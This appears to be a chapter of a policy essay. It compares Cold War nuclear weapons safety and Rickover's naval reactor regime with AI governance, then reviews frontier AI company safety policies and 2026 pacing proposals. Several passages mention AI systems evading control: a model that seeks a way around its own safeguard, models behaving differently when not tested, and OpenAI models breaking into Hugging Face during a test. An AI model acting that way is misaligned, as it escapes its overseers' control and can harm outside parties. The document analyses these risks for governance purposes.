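Wiesner reassured the military that commanders could keep the codes for the locks at any level of command. In an emergency, they could even give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been before the locks. But a lock does little to restrain a custodian who has the code, so the locks' value depended on who held the codes, which commanders could later change.

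Work on the most urgent weapons went quickly. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* dates the request for a lock on the Jupiter warhead to 24 April 1962 and its installation to 29 September. Kennedy's schedule called for a lock on every NATO weapon less than four years after the committee's tour. The president and the Joint Committee wanted the locks, and the money came from the AEC's budget. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers, resisted putting locks in its own bombs for almost twenty years.

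### A sixteen-year wait for safer bombs

The coded locks did little to prevent accidents. Stevens explains that a lock should open soon after an order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, while a safety switch should keep its circuit disconnected until the weapon is on its way to the target. Sandia gave the two jobs to separate parts and separate teams.

In March 1968, two months after Thule, Walske limited the chance of an accidental explosion caused by faulty components to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. Many older requirements had set the limit at "one in a million" without specifying whether this applied to one weapon or to the whole stockpile. Across a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, a lifetime chance of one in a million per weapon adds up to about a one in a hundred chance of an explosion, while one in a billion per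 weapon adds up to about one in 100,000.

Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to learn how accidents would affect them. They found that a charred circuit board could carry current and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. A part that they had expected to fail safely might therefore not do so in a fire.

By 1972, American weapons designers had a new safety system. Two strong switches inside a protected compartment keep power away from the detonators. One closes only when an operator enters a specific signal, and the other only when it senses motion that matches the weapon's flight. A deliberately weak part in the same compartment breaks early in a fire and leaves the bomb unable to explode. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* says that aircraft weapons came first in the safety studies partly because of frequent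 incidents involving the ready/safe switch. The first bomb with the new system, the B61-5, entered the stockpile in 1977.

Thousands of older bombs remained. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted to repair or retire them. Two of Sandia's vice presidents objected that this would imply the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that repairs would take money from research. Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, nevertheless warned the AEC of the danger in a letter dated 15 November 1974. He recommended repairing or retiring seven types of weapon and replacing four more over the next decade. Until then, he wrote, the country should keep the older ones on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

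Don Cotter, who had helped to develop the coded locks at Sandia, now held Walske's old post at the Pentagon. He reacted angrily to a briefing on the burned parts. Stevens describes the government's response as "mostly delaying actions" in the form of detailed studies. He was one of the campaigners and takes their side, but the official reviews support him on the delay. A presidential task group found in 1985 that the government had known how to improve safety since 1973 but had begun modifying weapons only in 1984. The group called this "distressing". By one estimate, repairing the Air Force's two most common bombs would cost $360 million, and the Pentagon did not want repairs to take money from new weapons.

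The Air Force also bypassed part of the new system on bombs carried by its old F-4 fighter-bombers. These planes could not send the B61-5 the required signal in flight, so the bomb had a switch on its case for bypassing one of the two strong switches. The Air Force chose to bypass it when crews loaded the bomb, so bombs on alert waited for weeks or months without one of their main protections. Sandia objected in December 1977, noting that F-4s had recently sent stray voltages to bombs and that in one case this had operated a safety component. Energy Department officials told the laboratory to stop replying to headquarters directly, and a review backed the Air Force's rules. Stevens believes that Sandia dropped the matter partly because the F-4 was about to leave this role.

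In 1989 Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins. The last of the weapons that most worried Peurifoy came off alert in 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter and twenty-two after Walske's standard. The Cold War was ending, so the military also had less reason to keep them on alert.

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

While Fowler was pressing for repairs, Congress was breaking up the AEC, the agency he wrote to. A 1954 law had required the AEC both to promote private nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the government's reactor scientists, doubted that it could judge reactors fairly while encouraging companies to build them. The 1973 oil crisis added a second reason for change, because the government wanted an agency that would develop all kinds of energy.

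The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nuclear research and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The law separated the promotion of civilian nuclear power from its regulation, but the agency that built nuclear weapons still oversaw their safety, together with the military that used them. Naval reactors also stayed outside the new commission's control.

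Weapons safety may even have suffered. Gordon Moe, who led a review of it for the Energy Department in 1988, believed the AEC had stood up to the military more firmly than its successors did. The Joint Committee, which had both overseen and strongly supported nuclear power, closed in 1977. In 1970, the White House had withdrawn the directive that gave the civilian agency its part in safety decisions, and the civilian and military sides took about thirteen years to negotiate a replacement.

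The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the officers who chaired the main safety groups came from the service that used the weapon, and most members reported to that service. It saw a conflict of interest, since a member who raised an awkward problem could harm his career. It recommended separate teams that would look for faults and could take disputes to the top of both departments. It also wrote that in any dispute, someone should have to prove that the weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

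### Luck or good design?

No American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that this record owed a good deal to luck. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory that in complicated systems with closely linked parts, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Organizations learn too little from these failures, because people protect their careers by hiding mistakes or blaming individuals.

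Sagan also argued that a backup can create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed at Thule was there to watch over a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If one of its bombs had exploded, the blast could have destroyed the station, and American commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

A 1962 incident supports his point about hidden mistakes. At an overseas base, personnel found that four bombs just removed from an alert aircraft had their safety switches set to armed. According to Stevens, the Defense Department did not count this as an accident, so official totals leave it out. But some people in the system clearly did learn from near misses. A Sandia engineer spent seven months tracing the cause and found that a loose nut inside the aircraft had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line.

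People who credit good design point out that at least one layer of protection held in every accident. An internal Sandia film about Goldsboro, which Wellerstein quotes, includes comments that the bomb "worked exactly like designed" but that all but one switch had operated. Todd La Porte, whose research on well-run hazardous organizations Sagan had criticized, replied in 1994 that he and his colleagues had never claimed such organizations could avoid every accident. They had studied how some kept failures rare, which is compatible with much of what Sagan found.

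The accident record is too short to show how large the risk was. The government lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about 5%. The record is therefore strong evidence only against risks above 9% per accident, and it is weaker still because many of the early bombs had no nuclear core inside. Showing from experience that the risk was as low as one in a million per accident would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

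Confidence in the modern standard has to come from engineering. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, argues that passive safety features, which protect a weapon without anyone having to act, can support claims that the risk is one in a million or one in a billion with only limited testing. His argument is a good reason to trust modern weapons more than the Goldsboro bomb, but it doesn't show that older bombs were safe during the decades they stayed on alert.

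### Where AI is different

The engineers at Sandia had to allow for fires, crashes and careless or malicious people, but not for a weapon that would look for a way around its own lock. A safeguard for AI models like those behind the Hugging Face breach has to work even though the model can respond to it.

Weapons engineers also understood the physics of the accidents they were trying to prevent. They could burn a circuit board, see where the current went and redesign the part. AI researchers can test how a model behaves, but they cannot yet trace most of its behavior to causes, and a model that passes a test may act differently elsewhere. Weaver supports a one-in-a-million claim about a bomb, but nobody can currently support one about an AI model.

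Delay was also less risky in the nuclear arms race than it could be in an AI race. The United States had thousands of weapons and could take one type off alert without losing its ability to retaliate. The repairs Peurifoy wanted required money and reduced readiness somewhat, but they did not give the Soviet Union time to overtake the United States. The military still resisted them for sixteen years. Opponents of a rule that used up part of a four-month lead over China would have a much better argument.

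## Submarine reactors in the American and Soviet navies

From the 1950s the American and Soviet navies raced to build nuclear submarines, and they ran their reactors under very different safety regimes. A submarine with a reactor can stay underwater for months, while a diesel-electric one must surface for air within days. The American *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, about three and a half years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine did. Over the following decades the Soviet navy had a series of serious reactor accidents, while the US Navy, by its own account, had none. No other Cold War case comes as close to a controlled comparison, although the two countries differed in much more than their safety regimes.

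### Rickover's office

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, led the American program from the late 1940s until 1982. He ran both nuclear propulsion for the Navy and naval reactor work for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and his combined office became known as Naval Reactors. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he told a House subcommittee that when responsibility is shared, nobody is responsible. He wanted one person to answer for research, construction, training, operation and repair.

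Rickover's office controlled the design of every reactor. He rejected proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper ones because he thought they all gave up sound engineering for better performance on paper. When others pressed him to cut radiation shielding, he replied that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. Operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship, partly on working reactors on land. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, and his staff approved the curriculum so that nobody else could lower the standard.

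Rickover also kept his own representatives in shipyards and factories. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, an official history (Duncan 1990), records that they wrote weekly reports for him alone and that people called them "Rickover's spies." When he found a fault, he could stop work and have equipment rebuilt, whatever the delay.

When Congress split the AEC in 1974, Naval Reactors continued to both promote and regulate its technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an expert advisory committee independently reviewed the safety of its ships, but Congress was Rickover's main protector and overseer. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. The Senate held up the Navy's whole promotion list until a special board promoted him.

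An executive order of 1 February 1982 kept the arrangement after he left (Reagan Library, 1982). One director heads both halves of the program for eight years and has direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy, who must both agree to dismiss the director early. Congress then passed a law that keeps the order in force until Congress changes it, so a president cannot withdraw it alone (LegalFix, *§ 2511. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*).

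### The loss of *Thresher*

Rickover's authority covered the reactor plant but not the rest of the submarine. Many seawater pipes outside the reactor plant had silver-brazed joints, in which a melted alloy fills the gap between two pipes. Brazing cost less than welding, but inspectors had no reliable way to check the joints. In November 1960 one of these joints failed on the *Barbel* while the submarine was near its maximum depth, and about eighteen tons of water came in before it surfaced.

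The Bureau of Ships, which was responsible for the rest of the vessel, told shipyards to inspect and replace some joints. Rickover went further in 1961 and ordered welded joints for the seawater piping under his control and for pipes that passed through reactor compartments. That April, shortly before the first sea trial of *Thresher*, he discovered that the shipyard had planned no special precautions for the submarine's deepest dive. He and his staff stayed up until two in the morning writing a procedure for descending in stages. During the trial, a gauge showed unexpected stress on the hull. Rickover stopped the dive even though he suspected, correctly, that the gauge was wrong.

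*Thresher* began a long overhaul at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in 1962. By then an ultrasonic test could find bad pipe joints, and the bureau asked the yard to try it. Inspectors checked 145 of the roughly 3,000 joints and rejected 14%, which implied more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. Checking more would have meant stripping insulation from pipes and missing the deadline, so the yard stopped. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the yard's report on the overhaul reached the bureau only after the submarine had sunk.

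*Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and that the resulting electrical damage had shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine. Retired officers and other volunteers who obtained the records through a lawsuit doubt this account. In an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association, they point out that the escort ship's crew did not hear major flooding. They mostly blame the Navy for increasing the maximum depth from 700 to 1,300 feet without adapting the design and procedures enough.

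Rickover's office may have contributed to the loss of *Thresher*. It had a procedure for using the heat left in a reactor after a shutdown to drive a submarine to the surface, but had not authorized it for *Thresher*. Another U.S. Naval Institute article recounts testimony by the chief of naval personnel that Rickover's strict selection had caused a shortage of experienced officers. The captain and his deputy had never served on a deep-diving submarine of this kind.

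Still, the same shipyard had built the submarine's reactor plant to a stricter standard than the rest of the vessel. The president of the court of inquiry told Congress that workers treated the design criteria outside the reactor plant as goals. Rickover enforced them as requirements inside it. He estimated that meeting the criteria throughout the submarine would add about 2% to its cost. Rickover was defending his own record, but even several times that amount would have been small compared with the loss of the Navy's newest submarine and its crew.

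### What certification requires

After the sinking, the Navy limited the depth of all its submarines and within two months created a safety program called SUBSAFE. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the program covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface, and the Navy certifies their design, materials, workmanship and tests.

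Every job must have a signed record, such as a weld form or the result of a pressure test. Without it, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Auditors check the records and inspect a sample of the equipment. The manager responsible for cost and schedule then presents the evidence to a senior official, with representatives of the engineering authority and the safety office present. Any of them can stop the process until the Navy has resolved a problem. The manager cannot waive a technical requirement to save time, because only the engineers can make that decision.

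A submarine needs one approval for sea trials and another for unrestricted service. Anyone who opens a certified system must sign for restoring it, and the Navy repeats the main audit after each major overhaul.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost another thirteen by 2003. It lost only one, *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* had no SUBSAFE certification, so five years after *Thresher* the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea. Sullivan argues that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. If so, the sinking is not evidence for certification. Many of the sixteen earlier losses involved much older designs, and better submarines would probably have lowered the rate somewhat even without SUBSAFE.

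The program also weakened for a time. In the mid-1980s a new, independent safety office found discrepancies in certified work. A group of senior engineers investigated and found that success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The *Thresher* inquiry had found the same attitude more than twenty years earlier. The Navy now requires its submarine workforce to listen each year to a recording of a hull collapsing.

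### The Soviet accidents

The first Soviet nuclear submarines had some advantages over American ones, but *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (The National Interest, 2017) argues that their designers traded safety for performance. On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, a reactor on the missile submarine K-19 lost its coolant. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crew members built one inside the radioactive compartment, and eight men died within weeks. A 1996 catalogue by NKS, a Nordic nuclear safety research body, also lists a reactor accident on another Soviet submarine, K-8, less than a year earlier.

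In May 1968 radioactive material leaked from one of the two reactors on the Soviet submarine K-27. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* lists nine dead and 83 injured. The navy could not repair the submarine and scuttled it in 1981. On 10 August 1985 workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, were refueling K-431 when they lifted the reactor lid incorrectly and pulled the control rods up with it. The resulting explosion killed ten people. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* reports that 49 members of the cleanup crew later showed symptoms of radiation sickness.

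Soviet leaders hurried the submarine K-19 into service to answer the American missile fleet, according to histories including one by the retired American captain Peter Huchthausen. Outsiders had no fairly accurate account of Soviet submarine disasters until after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005). Secrecy continued after the collapse. The environmental group Bellona (2003) recounts how the secret police held one of its authors, Alexander Nikitin, for eleven months over a report on the Northern Fleet. He proved that all his information came from open sources, and Russia's Supreme Court acquitted him in January 2000.

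The US Navy was secretive too. By 2020 it had published only 19 of the more than 1,700 pages of testimony about *Thresher* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2020). But in 1963 it had sent the court of inquiry's report to its fleet commanders, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had questioned admirals about the sinking. American secrecy kept information from the public, but some people who could demand repairs still received it. The Soviet Union had no comparable legislature, and its newspapers could not report accidents that the navy hid.

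### How much the safety regimes explain

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in reactor accidents between the two navies. *Chernobyl At Sea* counts eleven Soviet submarines that had nuclear accidents. If the Soviet fleet had accumulated 6,200 reactor-years, the figure two American naval officers give for their own fleet, it would have had about one accident every 560 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have had only a 4% chance of avoiding an accident over the 1,800 reactor-years Rickover reported in 1979.

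The American count of zero, however, relies on the Navy's own reports and its own definition of an accident. The NKS catalogue lists a possible American reactor accident in 1954 and warns that some of its assessments may be wrong. Undisclosed accidents in either navy would change the size of the gap.

Money and industrial quality probably explain part of the difference. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States with a smaller economy, and even a well-run safety office could not have quickly given it better pumps and welders. Some accounts also blame the decline of the Soviet military in the 1980s. A reference article from EBSCO connects the submarine accidents late in the decade with the war in Afghanistan. That may help explain Chazhma Bay, but K-19 and K-27 had their accidents long before the war.

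Reactor design also mattered. *Inventory and source term evaluation of the dumped nuclear submarine K-27* (Hosseini, Amundsen and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Norwegian radiation authority, states that K-27 used liquid metal as a coolant. But each navy chose its own designs, so treating design as a separate cause would hide part of what Rickover's regime achieved. He put a sodium-cooled reactor into the second American nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, and by 1960 he had replaced it with a water-cooled one.

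Comparing only reactor accidents also makes the American record look better than it was. The sinking of *Thresher* alone killed far more people than the roughly 27 who died immediately from the three Soviet accidents, and American wealth, skill and openness did not prevent it. Rickover had closely supervised the submarine's reactor, and the contrast between the reactor and the rest of the submarine is better evidence for strict standards than the contrast between the navies, because it leaves out most of the differences between the two countries. But *Thresher* is one ship, and nobody knows for certain why it sank.

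### What safety cost the Navy

The United States kept its lead despite Rickover's caution. *Nautilus* went to sea less than eight years after the Navy, which then had no nuclear shipyards or trained crews, first asked for a nuclear submarine. The Soviet navy later built submarines that could go faster and deeper than American ones, so Rickover's refusal to use lighter, riskier reactors probably did sacrifice some performance. But American submarines were quieter for most of the Cold War, and quietness is often more useful than speed in submarine warfare.

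Much of what made a reactor safe also made it useful in a war. A submarine whose reactor fails at sea cannot fight and may not get home. Rickover also expected a serious accident to set back the whole program. The trade-off between safety and speed was therefore milder than in the simple racing models, where every precaution slows the leader. Outside Rickover's domain, the Navy resisted when safety required a delay, as with *Thresher*'s pipes, just as it resisted repairs to nuclear weapons.

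Several conditions helped Rickover. Engineers understood the main danger, and they could test a reactor on land before sending one of the same design to sea. The Navy was also a dependable customer. Yang notes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that it has built at least one reactor every year since the 1950s. Suppliers who wanted its contracts had to meet Rickover's standards. He stayed long enough to see the results of his decisions, and the basic water-cooled design changed slowly after the first years. But the regime began before the technology was mature. There were no reactor codes or design guides when the work started, and his engineers wrote them while building the first reactors.

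Rickover's long tenure had drawbacks. The foreword to Duncan's history describes a "tyrant" who removed potential successors and took no account of his own failing powers. A country that copied his office without finding someone equally competent could give one official the same power without achieving the same safety.

### A Rickover for AI?

In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, published in War on the Rocks, naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez apply the case to AI. They propose a Navy office with one accountable leader and authority both inside and outside the service. Operators would learn enough theory to avoid trusting algorithms blindly. Their main aim, though, is to get AI weapons into the fleet sooner. They also warn that shutting down an AI system in battle may not be the safest choice. This is a reasonable military point, but it is troubling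 for anyone who relies on an off switch.

The Navy could govern its own AI weapons this way, but frontier developers are harder to control. Rickover could refuse to buy a contractor's reactor, but AI companies have millions of customers besides the government. A government would need a law to gain the power he had through contracts. It would also need inspectors as capable as the companies' engineers, and it could not order people to take the job.

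SUBSAFE's rule about evidence may be easier to borrow. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims. A regulator could refuse to approve a model without signed test records and give its safety staff a veto that the launch manager could not override. The records would show that the company had done the required tests, but a model, unlike a weld, may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

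Testing a prototype is also less reassuring for AI than it was for submarines, because the test itself can harm outsiders. Rickover's land reactors could fail far from the fleet, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI regulator would therefore need authority over a system before its first serious trial, when the regulator would know least about it.

Rickover doubted that copying one part of his program would work. He recalled an admiral with failing engines who asked for a single procedure and used it, but the engines kept failing. The Navy worked out its rules for the rest of the submarine gradually, changing the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times over eleven years before putting them into a manual in 1974. Submarines changed far less in those eleven years than AI models do in one.

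## Company pledges to pause, and how competition changed them

The government gave Rickover the power to stop a shipyard's work, but American AI companies mostly have to stop themselves. Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies describing when they would pause. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up one of the firmest of these promises, citing its competitors.

### How a safety policy works

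In a frontier safety policy, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. For each of these capability thresholds, the developer lists the safeguards it would need. In the strictest version, the developer also promises to stop if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

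Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment, which applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

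The company had already loosened some details. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its current security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. For example, it found that the three-month interval led teams to test more often at the expense of quality. But Anthropic wrote the rules, judged whether it had met them and decided when to change them.

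### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that could help people with basic technical training, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts able to design something new. The third threshold covers AI that could sabotage the organizations that rely on it, and the fourth covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

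For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies and, separately, an industry standard that it thinks every frontier developer should meet. It does not promise to meet that standard alone. At the lowest weapons threshold the two lists nearly match, because Anthropic already has most of the protections. At the automated research threshold they differ widely. Under the industry standard, a developer should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not get around the controls. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish what it finds. It writes that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own, so its firm commitments fall short of the industry standard at the threshold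 where it expects the most danger.

An appendix sets out when rivals' behavior would require Anthropic to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. The first three rows below summarize the appendix, and the last row shows the case it doesn't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
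| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A serious effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a race, but the appendix doesn't say how many months count as a "significant lead." According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the lead that would oblige Anthropic to stop will seldom exist.

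Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in April it added that it may do so in situations the appendix does not cover. Normally, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. If the main reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must both approve.

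The research threshold has been hard to define. One way to cross it is to make progress at twice the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October would put the company near this threshold, though the estimate is uncertain. In July Anthropic clarified that AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a model that can do so much research could be dangerous even if the overall pace stayed steady.

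Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. When it withdrew the promise, Anthropic said this had not happened yet.

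One can defend this as honesty, since a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to get outside review when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. The weak point is that the company itself decides when the danger is too great. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that he sees no explanation of why the company would notice that in time, or why it would then stop.

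### Rivals in other companies' policies

OpenAI's clause on competitors is older. When the current version of the company's Preparedness Framework came out in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival frontier developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can do this only if overall risk does not increase. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

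OpenAI's requirements hold until a rival does something specific that outsiders can usually see, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, although the phrase "may adjust" does not specify how much OpenAI could change its requirements.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company's refusal achieves less. But a second system that might escape its operators adds to the overall risk. If two careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. A rival's recklessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to relax the controls on its own models.

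Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the framework bars broad deployment until an internal body approves a safety case. The company also acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts similar ones. This gives executives an argument for dropping the measures when a rival has not adopted similar ones, though it does not permit them to do so. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tighter security but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

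### What conditional promises are worth

Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. They keep their promises whether they all pause or all race, and once they are racing, none of them has to pause first. Racing is sensible for each company, since it would lose customers and staff by pausing alone while most of the danger remained, but the promises then give the public no protection. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is even harder to trigger, because it applies only if every competitor near the frontier is careful.

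Even so, conditional promises can sometimes be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can keep to a safe pace if each expects the others to react and nobody can hide progress for long. Promises to match a rival's restraint could help create that expectation if companies could check on each other.

Anthropic's main defense is that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead. Gan's model only partly supports this, because one company's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The defense also assumes that the company staying in the race is careful, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach, though less severe.

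Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can get others to act more responsibly, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks this is a bad trade-off if the best company's safety is still far from adequate.

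The spread of safety policies partly supports Amodei. Eleven other developers followed Anthropic's example, and GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a long delay takes far more time away from development than publishing a policy does, so the success of the policies is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

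### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies addressed the problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to the letter and proposed a plan. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the behavior they feared. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

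His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right," and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about a system that escapes during research. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) also counts Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis,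 among those who endorsed variations of the idea. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the full plan.

The two governments were hostile. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese complaint had some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

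Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. Amodei compares a limit on AI systems building their successors to the SALT treaties, which capped Soviet and American missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, while a data center training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI offered a partial answer in November for companies willing to share data. It published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, asked others to do the same, and proposed using the figure to track pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But pretraining is only the first stage of training, and a company could keep this figure steady while making its models much more capable in later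 stages.

In September Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this let others watch the company but did not slow it down. Two months later Anthropic slowed down on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. It also began barring each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Neither measure depends on what rivals do, but Anthropic can end both.

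### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. He promised that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control and that the company would not redact findings merely because they were unfavorable. But in October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control in negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

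CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

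Other evaluators get less under the three tiers of access Anthropic is creating, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For now, the approval rule falls well short of the September promise, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

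Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In December, Zvi praised the companies for letting evaluators in but concluded that they had not provided the full employee-like access they promised, largely because they had intellectual property to protect.

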